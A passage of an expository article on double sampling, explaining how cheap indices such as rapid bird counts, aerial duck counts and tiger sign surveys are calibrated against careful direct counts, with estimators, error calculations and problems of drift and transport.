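# Calibrating proxy indicators against direct measurement

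## How a small direct survey corrects a cheap index

Calibrating a proxy indicator means fitting a cheap measurement to a small number of careful ones, so that people can use the cheap one where the careful one would cost too much. Wildlife biologists do this with animal counts, fishery managers with catches, and epidemiologists with test results. AI evaluators have begun to do it with test scores. The same terms apply in all these fields. The *target quantity*, N, is what somebody wants to know but cannot observe everywhere, such as the number of birds nesting on a stretch of tundra. The *proxy index*, I, is a cheap measurement that should vary with N, such as the number of birds an observer records on one quick visit. A *direct measurement* is a costly measurement that surveyors treat as the truth, or close to it. The *calibration sample* is the set of places where they take both the index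 and the direct measurement.

Arctic shorebirds are a convenient first example because the index and the direct measurement are both counts of the same birds. *Double sampling to estimate density and population trends in birds* (Bart and Earnst, 2002) describes three years of surveys on the tundra of northern Alaska. In the rapid survey, observers visited each plot once and covered about 10 hectares an hour. On a subsample of the plots, they made three thorough searches, which took about 3 hours per hectare, roughly thirty times the labour for the same ground. The thorough searches accounted for a fifth of the study's effort. On average, the rapid surveyors detected 79% of the birds present.

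That 79% is the *detection rate*, q: the amount of index that surveyors record per unit of the target quantity. In symbols,

$$I = qN, \qquad \text{so} \qquad N = \frac{I}{q}.$$

The *correction factor* is 1/q. Here it is 1/0.79, or about 1.27, so a rapid count of 100 birds becomes an estimate of 127. Bart and Hartley give the same rule for density in *DS-Software for analyzing data collected using double sampling* (2011), the manual for a US Geological Survey program. They multiply density by area to get population size. They also warn that, in most cases, an uncorrected index should not be used to estimate density or population size. Totals from such an index are generally useful only if the detection rate is close to 1.

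Surveyors use the index on a large sample and the direct measurement on a small part of it, a design statisticians call *double sampling*. The estimate depends heavily on how surveyors choose the small part. The share of birds detected varies around 79% with the observer, the weather and the vegetation, and a random subsample averages over this variation in the same proportions as the large sample does. Bart, Droege and colleagues (2004) state in *Density estimation in wildlife surveys* that an unbiased estimate requires randomly selected plots and intensive surveys that are themselves unbiased.

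### Three ways to apply the correction

Dividing by q is only one way to use the calibration sample, and the choice of method matters once the calibration plots differ a little from the rest. In an invented survey of 200 plots, the rapid count averages 12 birds per plot. Surveyors pick 20 plots at random and search them fully. On those 20, the rapid count averages 11 birds and the full search averages 15.4.

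The *ratio estimator* multiplies the index mean of the large sample by the direct mean over the index mean of the calibration sample:

$$\hat N = \bar I_{\text{all}} \times \frac{\bar N_{\text{cal}}}{\bar I_{\text{cal}}} = 12 \times \frac{15.4}{11} = 16.8.$$

The correction factor is 1.4, which corresponds to a detection rate of 71%.

The *difference estimator* takes the index mean of the large sample and adds the average error found in the calibration sample:

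$$\hat N = \bar I_{\text{all}} + (\bar N_{\text{cal}} - \bar I_{\text{cal}}) = 12 + 4.4 = 16.4.$$

The *regression estimator* fits a straight line to the 20 pairs of counts, with the full count on the vertical axis and the rapid count on the horizontal. If the slope of the line is b, then

$$\hat N = \bar N_{\text{cal}} + b\,(\bar I_{\text{all}} - \bar I_{\text{cal}}) = 15.4 + b.$$

A slope of 1.2 would give 16.6.

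*Double sampling* (2001), an article from Statistics Canada, lists these same three estimators among the uses of a second sample. Setting b to 1.4 in the last formula gives the ratio estimate, and setting it to 1 gives the difference estimate. All three start with the 15.4 birds of the full search and adjust for the searched plots being slightly poor, with an index of 11 against 12 overall. They differ only in how many real birds they count for each extra bird of index.

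The ratio estimator is the natural choice when the index is proportional to the quantity, so that a plot with an index of zero has no birds, and when the scatter around the line grows with the count. The difference estimator suits an index that is in the same units as the target and falls short of it by about the same amount everywhere, as when observers miss four or five birds per plot whether the plot holds ten or thirty. It needs no fitted slope or division, and with random selection it is unbiased for any calibration sample size. The regression estimator allows any straight line but requires estimating the slope. When the relation is curved, as it often is for fish catches, a single slope does not fit. When the index is a yes-or-no label, false positives and false negatives need separate rates.

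Lines that miss the origin are common in wildlife work, and Collins (2007) explains why in *Guidelines for Using Double Sampling in Avian Population Monitoring*. If there are few birds on each site and observers detect few of them, many sites with a rapid count of zero have birds on them. Collins ran simulations with an average of 3 birds per site, a detection rate of 0.2 and a moderately clumped distribution (a negative binomial with a shape parameter of 2). Those settings imply that a site with a count of zero still holds about 1.8 birds on average, and that each recorded bird adds about 1.9 to the expected number. The ratio estimator instead adds 5 birds for each one recorded and assigns none to a site with a count of zero. In a large random sample the two errors cancel in the mean, so the ratio estimate is still centred on the right answer, but it varies far more than it needs to depending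 on which sites fall into the calibration sample. Collins recommends seriously considering the regression estimator whenever counts and detection rates are both low.

Small samples also introduce bias. The ratio estimator divides by the index mean of the calibration sample, and a mean that is too low by chance raises the correction factor more than a mean that is too high by the same amount lowers it. Collins ran 50,000 simulated surveys for each setting and found that this bias becomes small once enough birds are detected, whether through more sites or better detection. To keep the bias under 5%, the rapid counts on the calibration sites need to record at least 24 birds in total at a detection rate of 0.2, or 16 at a rate of 0.5. Keeping it under 2% takes 48 and 32 birds. The regression estimator had negligible bias under most conditions. The exceptions were surveys in which a high proportion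 of sites had no birds, some of which produced no estimate. Even under those conditions, the bias was reasonably small with 20 or more calibration sites.

These results are more favorable to small surveys than the older rules of thumb. In his textbook *Sampling Techniques* (1977), William Cochran called for more than 30 calibration sites and a standard error below 10% of the mean on both counts. In *Calibrating population indices by double sampling* (1987), Eberhardt and Simmons had already simulated smaller samples of 5, 10 or 20 calibration sites, with five animals per site and a detection rate of 0.5. According to Collins, they found a bias below 5% and confidence intervals that were about right, but cautioned against applying the result to conditions they had not tested. Collins tested many more conditions and reached the same conclusion, though all of Collins's simulations assume that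 the full count is exact.

### How large the error is

A corrected estimate inherits error from both of its ingredients. The index mean would have come out differently on another 200 plots, and the factor would have come out differently on another 20. For the ratio estimator the relative errors combine roughly as

$$\left(\frac{\text{error of } \hat N}{\hat N}\right)^2 \approx \left(\frac{\text{error of index mean}}{\text{index mean}}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{\text{error of factor}}{\text{factor}}\right)^2.$$

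The exact formula also includes a term for the covariance of the two counts. The short version is accurate when the line through the calibration points passes close to the origin.

Suppose that the rapid count varies between plots with a standard deviation of 6 birds, and that the full counts scatter around 1.4 times the rapid count with a standard deviation of 4. The index mean over 200 plots then has a standard error of 0.42 birds, or 3.5%. The calibration factor, estimated from 20 plots, has a standard error of 0.08, or 5.8%. The combined standard error is 6.8%, so the estimate of 16.8 birds per plot has a 95% interval of about 14.6 to 19.0. Without the rapid counts, the surveyors would have had only the mean of the 20 full counts, 15.4 birds per plot, with a standard error of 13.5%, about twice as large.

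Adding more rapid plots would barely reduce the error. Increasing their number from 200 to 2,000 lowers it from 6.8% to 5.9%, and even an infinite number would leave it at 5.8%, the error of the correction factor itself. Adding 20 full searches while keeping the original 200 rapid plots would lower it to 5.4%. This limit on what rapid plots can achieve is easy to overlook because an index from thousands of plots has a very small standard error of its own. Reporting only that error makes the corrected number look much more precise than it is.

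The usual formulas also tend to underestimate the standard error slightly when the relative error of the estimate is large. In Collins's simulations, the calculated standard error was too small by less than 5% as long as the relative error stayed under 15%. Below that limit, 95% confidence intervals covered the true value more than 91% of the time, rising to more than 93% when the relative error was under 10%.

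None of these figures accounts for error in the direct measurement. If the thorough searchers find only 95% of the birds, they overstate the rapid survey's detection rate, which makes the correction factor and every corrected estimate 5% too low. The standard error does not reflect this bias. *Probability of detection of nests and implications for survey design* (2009) examined the assumption that searchers find every nest by comparing observers who had independently searched the same plots for shorebird nests. Their chance of finding an active nest varied substantially by species and stage of the nesting cycle, and less by site or nest density. Repeated visits help, but a crew could still have an excellent direct measurement for one species and a mediocre one for another on the same plot. If visits are independent, a crew that finds half the nests of one species on each visit would find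 87.5% of them in three visits, while a crew that finds 80% on each visit would find over 99%.

Nutrition researchers have a worse version of this problem, since they calibrate diet questionnaires against food records or one-day recalls, which are also imperfect. *Systematic review of statistical approaches to quantify, or correct for, measurement error* recommends repeating the correction under different assumptions about the error in the reference whenever the reference is imperfect. Bird surveyors could do the same by calculating how their estimate changes if the thorough search missed 5% or 10% of the birds.

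### When the cheap index is worth having

Rapid counts use money that could pay for full searches, so double sampling is worthwhile only if it works better than spending the whole budget on direct measurement. Whether it does depends on the correlation ρ between the index and the direct measurement across plots, and on the cost ratio c/c′, where c is the cost of a direct measurement and c′ is the cost of an index reading.

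With n direct measurements, n′ index readings and a standard deviation S of the target quantity between plots, the squared error of the regression estimator in large samples is close to

$$S^2\left(\frac{1-\rho^2}{n} + \frac{\rho^2}{n'}\right).$$

The index explains a share ρ² of the variation between plots, and the large sample averages that share down. Only the direct measurements can average down the rest. Write s for √(1−ρ²). If surveyors divide a fixed budget between the two kinds of count in the best possible way, the standard error comes out at s + ρ√(c′/c) times what direct measurement alone would have achieved for the same money. That multiple is below 1 exactly when

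$$\frac{c}{c'} > \frac{1+s}{1-s},$$

which is the condition that goes back to Cochran. The table gives this break-even cost ratio for several correlations. Its last column gives the multiple for a direct measurement that costs thirty times as much as the index, about the proportion of labour in the shorebird surveys.

| Correlation ρ | Break-even cost ratio | Standard error at a cost ratio of 30, as a share of the error from direct measurement alone |
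|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.9 | 49% |
| 0.9 | 2.5 | 60% |
| 0.8 | 4 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 14 | 96% |
| 0.3 | 42 | 101% |

The gains are smaller than most people would guess. An index that has a correlation of 0.8 with the direct measurement, at one thirtieth of the price, reduces the error by only a quarter. At a correlation of 0.5, the index is barely worth collecting.

If a thorough search costs 30 times as much as a rapid count and the two correlate at 0.8, surveyors should search only about one plot in seven but spend about 80% of the budget on those searches. Even at a correlation of 0.95, the searches should take nearly two thirds of the budget. Bart and Earnst gave theirs a fifth of the effort. They had to consider more than this formula, but unless the two counts agreed almost perfectly, the detection rate was probably the larger source of error in their estimates, and an extra day of thorough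 searching would have reduced the error more than an extra day of rapid counts.

Sometimes a cheap index is not worth using at all. Collins found this for the American black duck in a survey of eastern Canada that used an airplane for the rapid count and a slower helicopter for the nearly complete one. On one hundred 29-kilometre segments in 2003, the airplane crew averaged 0.76 black ducks and the helicopter crew 3.30, a factor of 4.34. With the ratio estimator, even a free rapid count makes the estimate less precise if its correlation with the full count is below a minimum: half the correction factor times the standard deviation of the index, divided by the standard deviation of the full count. For the black duck this minimum was 0.25, and the observed correlation was 0.16. Multiplying such a noisy count by more than four adds more error than the extra coverage removes. The regression estimator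 does better because it can give a poor index a shallow slope, but it did not make the airplane count worthwhile either. A segment cost $61 by airplane and $1,135 by helicopter, a ratio of about 19, while Cochran's condition requires a ratio of over 150 at a correlation of 0.16. At those prices the correlation would have had to reach about 0.44.

### Error in the index, and which way to fit the line

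The slope in the regression estimator is flatter than the correction factor, 1/q, whenever the index contains random error. Suppose the index is a bird count equal to q times the true number plus random error, which might arise because a bird happened to fly up or an observer looked away. The highest counts are then partly due to errors that raised the count, so those plots hold fewer birds, on average, than the count multiplied by 1/q, while the plots with the lowest counts hold more. A line that predicts the true number from the count must therefore have a slope flatter than 1/q. Epidemiologists call the general effect attenuation or regression dilution, as in *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation*.

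The alternative is to fit the line with the count on the vertical axis and the true number of birds on the horizontal. Its slope estimates q directly, because the chance variation in the count is now in the variable that the line predicts, where it averages out. Inverting the equation then gives an estimate of the number of birds from the count. This method is called *inverse regression*. Regressing the true number on the count instead gives a slope equal to ρ² times the inverted one, so the two methods agree only when the correlation is perfect.

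The two lines can give widely different estimates. With the same calibration means of 11 and 15.4, a true factor of 1.4 and a correlation of 0.8, the inverted line has a slope of 1.4. The direct line's slope is the squared correlation times that, 0.64 × 1.4, or about 0.9. For a plot with a rapid count of 21, ten above the mean, the inverted line gives an estimate of 29.4 birds and the direct line gives 24.4.

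Which estimate is right depends on the question. If the plot comes at random from the same population as the calibration plots, 24.4 is the better guess, because the direct line accounts for the fact that plots with 29 birds are rare there. The inverted line is better for learning how the index responds to the quantity, or for use on a population with a different average, because the direct line depends on the abundance in the calibration plots. In *A Comparison of Double Sampling Regression Estimators*, Clason and Southward compare Cochran's estimator with one that explicitly models the error in the index. Flattening does not harm Cochran's estimate of a population mean when both samples come at random from that population, because the estimator needs only the line that best predicts N from I, and the average of the direct measurements anchors that line.

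At Collins's sparse sites, with 3 birds per site and a detection rate of 0.2, the direct regression line was about 1.8 birds plus 1.9 for each bird recorded. If the population halves to 1.5 birds per site the next year and the detection rate stays the same, the rapid count averages 0.3. Dividing by 0.2 gives the correct 1.5, but the old regression line gives 2.4 and so misses more than half of the decline. The regression line was the more precise estimator in the calibration year, but it is badly wrong a year later even though observers and birds behave as before.

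### Drift, and the use of a factor somewhere else

More often the detection rate does change. Taking logarithms of I = qN, and comparing two dates, gives

$$\Delta \log I = \Delta \log N + \Delta \log q.$$

By definition, the change in the log of the index is the change in the log of the quantity plus the change in the log of the detection rate. Nobody can separate these two terms using the index alone. If the detection rate slips from 79% to 71% over ten years while the number of birds stays the same, the index falls by 10%, just as it would if a tenth of the birds had gone and the detection rate had not changed. Such a change in the relation between index and quantity is called *drift*, and neither a longer series nor a larger sample of plots reveals it.

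A detection rate can drift for many reasons at once. DeCesare and colleagues (2016), writing on moose surveys, split the chance of sighting an animal into three probabilities: that it is inside the survey area, that it is then not completely hidden by vegetation, and that the observer then sees it. The overall rate is the product of the three, so a change in any one of them directly changes the index. Vegetation that thickens over twenty years would lower the second probability, even under strict rules about flying height or observer training.

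Researchers have disagreed about how much this should worry people who run index surveys. Pollock, Nichols and colleagues (2002) argue in *Large scale wildlife monitoring studies* that comparing an index across space and time requires a constant probability of detection, and that this assumption is clearly invalid in many field studies. Bart and colleagues replied that the common claim about trends is mathematically incorrect, because a trend estimate requires only that the detection rate itself have no long-term trend. They think many well-designed surveys probably come close to meeting this condition.

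Bart and colleagues are right about the mathematics, as the identity shows. If the detection rate varies randomly by 10% from year to year, a comparison of two single years is off by about 14%, which makes it useless for most purposes. A trend line through twenty years is off by only about 0.4 percentage points a year, because the variations largely cancel. However, a steady loss of 1% a year in the detection rate adds a false decline of 1% a year to the trend, no matter how long the series runs. Bart and colleagues judge that real surveys are probably free of such steady losses, but this is an empirical question, and no index can confirm their judgement. Their point also does not help with comparisons between places, where there is no long run over which differences in vegetation could cancel.

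In practice, the two camps recommend much the same thing, which is to build direct measurement into the survey. A surveyor who repeats the direct measurement, every year if possible, can estimate the change in q and subtract it. According to the North American Bird Conservation Initiative (NABCI), surveys by the Program for Regional and International Shorebird Monitoring include intensive searches on a subset of plots, as part of a plan to cover the North American Arctic at regular intervals over two decades.

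*Transport*, the use of a correction from one place, period or group on another, raises the same difficulty even when no time has passed. A high correlation in the calibration sample does not rule this out, because correlation measures how tightly the points lie around their own line, not where the line would lie elsewhere. For example, two regions might each have a correlation of 0.95 between rapid and full counts, but detection rates of 79% in one and 50% in the other, perhaps because the second has taller vegetation. A surveyor who applies the first region's correction factor of 1.27 to the second will report only 63% of the birds there, with a small standard error. Conversely, an index with a mediocre correlation may have the same detection rate everywhere, in which case the same factor works in each place and the surveyor needs only enough counts to average out the noise.

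*Shorebird surveys in western Alaska* had to rely partly on detection rates from another region. Crews made rapid counts on 224 plots in and around four wildlife refuges and recorded 2,163 pairs of shorebirds, of which they judged 1,485 to be nesting on the plots. The detection rates came from intensive plots in northern Alaska and from two plots on the Yukon Delta. Using the northern rates was reasonable because the survey method and the tundra birds were similar, but two local plots can do little to test whether those rates apply on the delta. With the scatter in the worked example above, two full searches estimate a correction factor to within about 18%, so the delta's detection rate would have had to differ from the northern one by about a third before the local plots could clearly show the difference.

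## Counting ducks from the air

Each May and early June, crews in small airplanes count ducks across Alaska, much of Canada and the north-central United States, while other crews count part of the same ground on foot. The US Fish and Wildlife Service and the Canadian Wildlife Service have run this survey with other agencies since 1955, and American officials use the results to set hunting rules. For the main survey area of about 1.3 million square miles, *Waterfowl Population Status, 2026* (Dooley, Rhodes and Zimpfer, 2026) gives a total of 33.4 million ducks, with a standard error of 0.6 million. This is close to the 2025 total and 6% below the average since 1955. The mallard estimate is 5.9 million, with a standard error of 0.2 million, which is 26% below the mallard average.

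The airplane crews recorded only a fraction of these birds. According to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Waterfowl Breeding Population and Habitat Survey*, a pilot and an observer fly along fixed lines, called transects, about 50 metres above the ground. Together they count the birds in a strip 400 metres wide, divided into segments 29 km long. The transects lie in more than 50 strata, regions defined by habitat and political boundaries. The crew records drakes, pairs and mixed groups but ignores lone hens, which are drab and often on a nest. The Service's *Survey Techniques and Protocols* describes how analysts double the count of lone drakes for most species to account for unseen mates, so the index already includes an assumption about how many drakes are paired.

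On a subset of the segments, ground crews count the same strip and record birds in nearly the same way. The ground count divided by the air count is the *visibility correction factor*, the survey's name for 1/q, and analysts apply it as a ratio estimator. In its manual, the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service prescribes a separate factor for each species in each crew area, meaning the group of strata that one crew flies. The estimate for a stratum is then

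$$\hat N = \text{area} \times \text{density seen from the air} \times \text{correction factor},$$

and the sum over all strata gives the total.

Each duck seen from the air can represent many more in the final estimate. In one stratum of the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Waterfowl Breeding Population and Habitat Survey for Southern and Central Alberta* (2003), the airplane crew covered 256.5 of 26,448 square miles, so each bird in the count, after correction for birds the crew missed, represented 103 birds. The final estimate of 329,700 mallards implies a corrected count of about 3,200 on the strips. If the crew saw about half of the mallards present, as crews did in the 1960s, it recorded about 1,600, and each of those represented some 200 birds in the estimate.

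### Why the survey needed a factor

In its first years the survey produced only an uncorrected index, and biologists soon had reason to distrust it. Martinson and Kaczynski review the early evidence in *Factors Influencing Waterfowl Counts on Aerial Surveys, 1961-66* (1967). On a study area at Redvers, Saskatchewan, J. H. Stoudt had found that the share of ducks seen from the air rose every year from 1952 to 1954. As water levels fell, the ponds receded from the vegetation around them, and the ducks lost their cover.

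This kind of drift is particularly harmful because drought also affects the number of ducks. Suppose a dry spell halves a population from 4,000 to 2,000 while the share seen rises from 40% to 50%. The air count falls from 1,600 to 1,000, a drop of 37.5%, which understates the decline by a quarter. In a wet year, the share seen falls as the population grows, so the count understates the increase.

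The index also distorted the mix of species. Crews cannot identify every duck, and analysts used to assign the unidentified ones to species in proportion to the identified ones. This gave too many birds to conspicuous species and too few to the rest. To measure these errors, the two national wildlife services began comparing air and ground counts in 1959. Martinson and Kaczynski found that the air counts usually included about 60% of the most conspicuous species and 10% of the least conspicuous, so correcting them meant multiplying by factors of about 1.7 and 10. The factor was about 2 for mallards and about 8 for blue-winged teal. The air counts usually included between 20% and 40% of all ducks. The share was about a third in Canada but under a quarter in the Dakotas and western Minnesota, mainly because blue-winged teal are so common there. A single factor for all ducks would therefore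 change with the mix of species, even if the visibility of each species stayed the same.

Changes of crew also affected the counts. In Alberta, the uncorrected mallard index fell 60%, from 835,000 in 1964 to 335,000 in 1965, but both members of the airplane crew had changed in between. The corrected estimates fell 40%, from 1,482,000 to 890,000. These figures imply that the old crew recorded 56% of the mallards and the new crew 38%. On a log scale, the lower detection rate accounts for about 44% of the fall in the index. Applying the 1964 correction factor to the 1965 count would have given an estimate of about 595,000 mallards, a third too low.

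Martinson and Kaczynski also identified a weakness in the corrections. Planners had placed the comparison transects where ponds and ducks were plentiful so that crews could collect enough data in a short time. But in 26 of 34 comparisons, crews recorded a smaller share of the birds where duck density was higher. If that pattern is real, the correction factors are too large for ordinary transects, and the corrected totals are too high.

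The evidence for the pattern is weaker than it looks, because random error alone would produce some of it. Martinson and Kaczynski sorted transects by the ratio of air count to ground count and then compared their densities, which also came from the ground count. A ground count that is too high by chance therefore lowers the ratio and raises the density. They also thought crews might search harder on comparison transects, which would offset the bias. They judged the corrected numbers plausible compared with hunting and mortality data, but advised matching any new comparison transects to the surrounding area.

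### Which regions get a new factor each year

Only part of the survey area has a ground count every year. *Composite Analysis of Black Duck Breeding Population Surveys in Eastern North America* (Zimmerman, Sauer and colleagues, 2012) describes the model that the eastern survey uses. The table combines the methods in that paper with those that Dooley and colleagues describe.

| Region | Source of the factor | What the correction assumes |
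|---|---|---|
| Canadian prairies and parklands, north-central United States | Ground counts on a subset of segments, every year | Ground crews find nearly every bird, and their segments represent the crew area |
| Some northern regions of the main survey area | Past comparisons of airplane and helicopter counts | The detection rate has not changed since those flights |
| Eastern strata with both airplane transects and helicopter plots | Helicopter total over airplane total, for all years in which both surveys ran | The ratio has no trend, and helicopter crews find nearly every bird |
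| Eastern strata with airplane transects only | Helicopter counts on selected segments, from 1999 to 2004 in the original model | The old ratio still holds, including in years and strata without helicopter flights |

Cost explains much of this arrangement. Ground crews need roads, which the northern forests lack, and the Fish and Wildlife Service says helicopters are too expensive for extensive double sampling there. In 2026 the three northern regions, which stretch from Alaska to western Ontario, held 16.6 million of the survey's 33.4 million ducks. Some of those birds live within reach of ground crews, who have worked in central Alberta, so the share that depends on old factors is probably less than half. Still, a 10% error in the factors for all three regions would shift the total by about 1.7 million ducks, nearly three times its standard error. An old factor's standard error covers only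 the sampling error of the old flights, so it doesn't include error from any changes since then.

The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Breeding Waterfowl Habitat Conditions* notes that water levels vary less from year to year in the north than in the southern breeding areas. The effect that Stoudt found should therefore be weaker there, which is one argument for relying on old factors. Steady water doesn't reduce the effect of crew changes, however, and the Alberta case suggests that this effect can be just as large.

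The historical record has a similar gap. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *WBPHS Visibility Correction Factors, 1955-Present* lists a factor for each species, stratum and year, except 2020 and 2021. But regular ground crews began only in 1961 in Canada and 1974 in the United States. The factors for earlier years must therefore come largely from other years, and the early estimates are part of the long-term averages used to judge each new one.

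### Species with too few birds

Even where ground crews work every year, they may find too few birds of a species to estimate its factor. In *A critical review of the aerial and ground surveys of breeding waterfowl* (1995), Graham Smith dealt with this by requiring the rapid counts to record at least 40 birds across all the calibration segments, according to Collins, who calls the criterion arbitrary. Collins's simulations suggest that it is stricter than necessary for controlling bias, unless the detection rate is low and the survey can tolerate very little bias.

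A correction factor based on 40 birds counted from the air is still rough. If the birds are seen as 20 independent pairs, chance alone gives the air count a relative error of about 22%, and the error is larger if they are in flocks. For a species with a factor of 8, ground crews would have to find about 320 birds to match those 40.

When there is too little data for a species, analysts can add data from other strata or other years. In 2003 the two strata of central Alberta had only 12 segments with both air and ground counts, too few to calculate accurate correction factors for all species. Analysts added the segments from the southern stratum with the most similar habitat, and the standard errors became acceptable. The southern strata kept factors based on their own 37 segments. The eastern survey has pooled its helicopter comparisons over several years. Collins points out that this requires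 a different formula for the variance.

Even after pooling, the estimate for goldeneyes in central Alberta rose implausibly, from 31,300 in 2002 to 161,400 in 2003. Breeding cannot multiply a duck population by five in one year, so the increase must come from birds moving in, chance in the air count, error in the factor, or a mix of these.

### This year's factor or an average of earlier ones

Pooling over years reduces sampling error but ignores real differences between years. Let σ² be the sampling variance of one year's factor and δ² the variance of the true factor from year to year, and suppose that the yearly deviations are independent. This year's estimate then has an expected squared error of σ². The average of m earlier years, used in its place, has an expected squared error of

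$$\frac{\sigma^2}{m} + \delta^2\left(1 + \frac{1}{m}\right).$$

The first term is the sampling error, which averaging reduces. The δ²/m in the second term arises because the earlier years had deviations of their own, which average out too. The remaining δ² is this year's deviation, about which the earlier years provide no information. The average is better when

$$\frac{\delta^2}{\sigma^2} < \frac{m-1}{m+1}.$$

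With ten earlier years, this means that δ must be less than about 90% of σ.

The choice should therefore differ between species. Suppose the true factor varies by 15% from year to year, and the survey estimates it to within 8% for an abundant duck but only to within 30% for a sparse one. These values are invented, but the 30% is plausible for a species that barely meets Smith's minimum and occurs in flocks.

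| Species | Error of this year's factor | Error of the average of 10 earlier years | Error of the best weighted mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abundant | 8% | 15.9% | 7.1% |
| Sparse | 30% | 18.4% | 15.7% |

Switching from this year's factor to the average would double the error for the abundant duck but cut it by more than a third for the sparse one. The last column combines the two estimates, weighting each by the inverse of its squared error. This year's factor gets 80% of the weight for the abundant duck and 27% for the sparse one. The combination has a smaller error than either estimate alone, but it requires a rough value for δ, which takes many years of comparisons to learn.

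The formula fails if visibility has a trend, because the deviations are then not independent. Suppose the share of birds seen rises by 2% a year. An average over the previous ten years is centred five and a half years back, so the factor and the population estimate are both about 11% too large. Averaging over twenty years would roughly double the error, although by the formula it should shrink. If visibility drifts gradually, recent years should get more weight, as in models where the factor follows a random walk.

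How much a trend distorts comparisons between years depends on how analysts calculate the average. With a moving average of the last ten years, every estimate is too high by about the same proportion, so the population trend is correct once the average has settled. A single factor for all years adds the full 2% a year to the estimated population trend. The eastern survey uses such a factor for its airplane counts. In strata that also have helicopter plots, it averages the corrected airplane estimate with the helicopter estimate, which roughly halves the false trend if helicopter visibility is stable.

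Ducks can also change their visibility by moving. In *Factors affecting visibility rate of aerial waterfowl surveys*, David Smith (1995) simulated wintering ducks that shifted between open and wooded wetlands in the Mississippi valley. He found that these shifts affect the chance of detecting a real change in numbers, and advised comparing only years in which 70% of the population was likely to be on open wetlands. A yearly correction would avoid discarding the other years, but the winter survey had none.

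### Ground crews also miss birds

All these corrections take the ground count as the truth. Pearse, Gerard and colleagues (2008), in *Estimation and Correction of Visibility Bias in Aerial Surveys of Wintering Ducks*, list this among the method's assumptions, along with its high cost as a drawback. Suppose that ground crews find a share g of the birds. The factor they produce is then g/q instead of 1/q, and the estimate becomes

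$$\hat N = qN \times \frac{g}{q} = gN.$$

The airplane's detection rate cancels, but the ground crew's still affects the estimate. If ground and helicopter crews everywhere found 90% of the ducks, the true total for 2026 would be 37.1 million instead of 33.4 million, a difference of about six times the standard error. Surveying more segments would not reduce this error, because all the crews share it. Random errors in the factors of different crew areas partly cancel when analysts add the areas together, so eight equal areas with independent errors of 10% give a total with an error of only 3.5%. But if every ground crew misses 10% of the ducks, the total is also missing 10%.

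A constant g would do little harm to hunting rules that depend on whether ducks are increasing, because it cancels out of any ratio between two years. But g probably varies with habitat. Martinson and Kaczynski warned that in the parklands, ducks may leave tree-lined ponds before the ground crew sees them. A. G. Smith's careful study in Alberta found that airplane crews saw a larger share of the ducks in open grassland than in parkland, but later comparisons in the same province suggested the reverse for mallards. Incomplete ground counts in the parklands could explain this contradiction, because they would make airplane crews there seem to have seen a larger share of the ducks than they did. Wetter conditions during Smith's study and later clearing of the land could also explain it.

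One way to correct for missed ducks is to have two observers or crews search the same ground independently and compare their records. If one crew finds 80 ducks, the other finds 75, and 66 ducks are on both lists, the second crew has found 66 of the first crew's 80, or 82.5%. Dividing the second crew's 75 ducks by 0.825 gives an estimate of 91 ducks, 11 more than the higher count. The method cannot account for ducks so deep in the reeds that neither crew could find them. Pearse and colleagues note that it also becomes difficult with large numbers of birds, because observers have to work out which birds they both saw.

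Helicopters offer a second check, and often the only practical one in the northern forests, but their crews also miss birds. Zimmerman and colleagues state that neither helicopters nor airplanes produce a complete count. Gabor (1995) calculated a correction factor of 2.09 for helicopter surveys of duckling broods in boreal forest, meaning that the crews found fewer than half of the broods. This factor does not apply to the spring survey, which counts adult ducks in May, but it shows that a helicopter count can itself need a large correction.

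Pearse and colleagues avoided the problem by creating a population of known size. They set out 81 groups of duck decoys on 28 transects in Mississippi and had an observer count them from an airplane. The observer found larger groups more easily on open water and counted an average of 78% of the decoys in the groups found. Correcting a real winter survey for missed groups and for undercounting within groups raised the estimate from 265,000 to 368,000 ducks. The standard error rose from 23,000 to 36,000, or from 8.6% to 9.8% of the estimate, because the corrections were themselves uncertain. Decoys do not dive, hide or fly away from an approaching airplane, so the method still relies on the assumption that observers detect and count live ducks as well as they do decoys.

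Another approach is statistical. In the east, Zimmerman and colleagues used a hierarchical model, which estimates all strata and years together so that estimates with little data can draw on the rest. They had too few helicopter comparisons for black ducks to estimate a separate visibility factor for every stratum in every year, so they modelled visibility as the sum of a year effect and a stratum effect. They included the uncertainty in visibility when estimating the total. For 2011, they estimated 901,700 black ducks, with a 95% interval from 715,200 to 1,274,000.

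The model makes good use of limited comparisons, but it cannot estimate how many birds the helicopter crews missed. An international committee had agreed to use the helicopter plots as the benchmark, so the model scales the airplane counts up to the level of those plots. Any shortfall in the helicopter counts therefore passes into the total exactly as g does above.

The benchmark also depended on how analysts counted pairs. Male and female black ducks look alike from the air, and earlier helicopter observations had suggested that about half of the apparent pairs were two males, each with an unseen mate. Analysts therefore counted every group of two as three birds. A later review of observations from Quebec and New Jersey found that most such groups were a male and a female. Dooley and colleagues report that analysts have counted each group as two birds since 2023 and have recalculated the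 entire series.

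## Estimating tigers from their tracks

The duck survey measures a new correction factor in each region where ground crews can work. India's national tiger survey, as officials designed it in the 2000s, had to extrapolate much further, applying a calibration from a small number of forests with cameras to vast areas without them.

Forest staff had tried to count every tiger in the country by recognising individuals from their *pugmarks*, or footprints. *Science deficiency in conservation practice* (Karanth, Nichols and colleagues, 2003) argued that this census failed to measure absolute numbers, which was its only aim. Officials were still reporting good numbers when poaching wiped out the tigers of Sariska Tiger Reserve in 2004. The prime minister set up a task force the next year, and its members named the lack of a credible survey as a major problem.

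Camera traps give much better counts. Biologists can identify each tiger in the photographs by its unique stripe pattern. They use how often the same tigers reappear to estimate how many the cameras missed, a method called *capture–recapture*. But these intensive methods suit reserves of a few hundred square kilometres, as Karanth, Gopalaswamy and colleagues (2011) note in a study of tiger signs. Surveys of whole landscapes usually depend on tracks and droppings (*scats*).

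### The calibration on 21 sites

Jhala, Qureshi and Gopal (2011), in *Can the abundance of tigers be assessed from their signs?*, linked the two methods by double sampling, taking both measurements at 21 sites in central and northern India in 2006 and 2007. The sites covered 5,185 square kilometres, about a tenth of the forest with tigers in those regions. For the direct measurement, biologists placed a camera unit in every cell of a 2 km grid and left it there for 20 to 96 days. For the index, they walked 5 km searches along dirt roads, dry streambeds and animal trails, and recorded every set of tiger tracks and every scat. The sign survey cost about $1,240 per site, compared with about $17,000 for the cameras, and needed roughly a third of the labour.

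Jhala and colleagues then fitted a regression that predicts tiger density from both kinds of sign. With D as tigers per 100 square kilometres, P as track sets per kilometre and S as scats per kilometre, their equation is

$$\hat D = -0.31 + 3.84\,P + 4.07\sqrt{S}.$$

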